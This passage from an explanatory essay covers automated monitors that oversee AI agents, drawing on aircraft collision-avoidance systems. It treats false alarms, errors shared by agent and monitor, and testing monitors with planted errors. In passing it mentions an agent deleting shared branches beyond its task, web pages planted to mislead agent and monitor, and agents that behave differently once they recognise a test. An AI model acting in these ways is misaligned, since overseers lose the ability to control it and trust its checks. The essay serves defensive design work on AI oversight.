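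There is so much activity that software has to review it first, and people can examine only a small part of it. The developer's settings for the monitor determine which part they see. Aircraft designers face a similar choice about alarms. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the alarm system may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached V1, because an earlier alarm could distract the pilots. An AI monitor could likewise block a dangerous command immediately and send the evidence to a person afterwards. It would need to alert someone immediately only if a person could still do something useful that the monitor couldn't.

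The success of Auto GCAS is only limited evidence that AI monitors will work, because their task is so different:

| | Auto GCAS | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it must recognise | A flight path that is about to meet mapped ground | An action that is harmful in its context |
| What it can do | Roll level and pull up | Block the action, pause the agent or alert a person |
| Whether the danger can adapt | The ground can't | An agent or an attacker may learn what the monitor misses |
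| What tests can establish | How it performs on known aircraft and terrain | How it performs on models and tasks like those in the test |

The context is often the hardest part for a monitor to judge, as when the agent told to clean up old branches tried to delete those on the shared server. An attacker may also put instructions on a web page the agent reads, to mislead both the agent and the monitor.

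False alarms accumulate over a long task. If a monitor stops one in 1,000 harmless actions, the chance of at least one needless stop in a turn of 540 steps is about 42 per cent. At one in 100, a needless stop would be almost certain, and at one in 10,000 the chance would be about 5 per cent. A user who returns in the morning to find that an overnight job stopped after ten minutes may well switch the monitor off, as pilots did with the early warnings on the F-16.

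### Shared errors and the problem of checking the checker

Inagaki and Sheridan multiplied the probabilities in their braking model because they assumed the computer's two checks fail independently. That assumption is much less safe for an AI monitor and the agent it supervises, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. A misunderstanding that leads the agent to take a dangerous action may also lead the monitor to approve it.

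Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions when its errors are independent of the agent's. Adding a second, equally good monitor with independent errors would cut the misses to 1 per cent. If half of the dangerous actions instead come from a misunderstanding that the agent and both monitors share, one monitor misses all of these and 10 per cent of the rest, or 55 per cent in total. Adding the second reduces this only to 50.5 per cent.

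A different kind of check would help more than another similar model. For example, a simple program could reject any email containing an order number that doesn't belong to the recipient. It couldn't assess the agent's intentions, but the agent's misunderstanding wouldn't affect its check. A monitor from another company might also make different mistakes from the agent, although models trained on similar public text may still share some.

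People can test a monitor with planted errors, just as they can test a human reviewer. If the monitor catches all 300 dangerous actions in a random sample, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of actions of that kind. The test provides little evidence about dangers nobody thought to plant. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and any update to the agent or the monitor can make the old result unreliable.

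Reviews should also cover actions that the monitor allowed. A company that reviews only alarms will find every false alarm but hardly any missed dangers. Each review will then make the monitor seem too strict, so staff will keep loosening it until a serious failure shows that they have gone too far. Regularly checking a random sample of allowed actions would give them some evidence of missed dangers, though it is a poor way to find very rare ones.

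Giving every checker its own checker would never end, but each layer can be simpler than the one below it. A fixed program can confirm that the monitor has returned a verdict on every action, and can pause the agent if one is missing. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, but it can't judge whether the verdicts are correct, so it catches only failures such as a crashed or bypassed monitor.

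Designers can also limit what a faulty supervisor can do. In LeClair and colleagues' civilian design, the collision system sends its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which moves the aircraft only at normal rates, whatever the command. The pilot can also disconnect the system, though LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that a single fault could still become dangerous if the pilot didn't respond in time. Similarly, an AI monitor that can only pause an agent is less dangerous than one that can rewrite the agent's work or delete files. Even a pause can do harm if the agent is halfway through moving a database, so the designer has to work out beforehand how to stop the agent safely.

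### What remains for people to decide

When a machine has the authority to intervene, people still have to decide what it should protect and how many mistakes are acceptable, and they can usually take weeks to do so. On the F-16, they had to decide how close to the ground a pilot may fly before the machine takes over. For the shop's refund agent, the owner could let a monitor hold any email that seems to contain another customer's data, without letting it cancel the refund or close anyone's account.

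An employee would then judge the held emails. Some would be legitimate, such as one to a man who manages his elderly mother's orders. The employee could release that email and record why, while the agent continued with other customers. If the employee had to release hundreds a day, the shop's reviewer would be overloaded again, and the owner would need to improve the monitor or reduce what the agent may send.

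People also have to revise the supervisor when it makes mistakes or circumstances change. LeClair and colleagues describe a limited test of an experimental civilian system, with 53 flights and about 61 hours of flying. The system caused few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical software deficiencies. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that developers are still expanding and upgrading the military version more than a decade after it entered service.

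The shop's owner should decide before launch what result would make them withdraw the monitor's authority. For instance, if a weekly sample of 200 released emails contained even one leak, they might return to human approval for all emails with attachments. Work would slow for a few days while someone found out why the monitor missed the leak.
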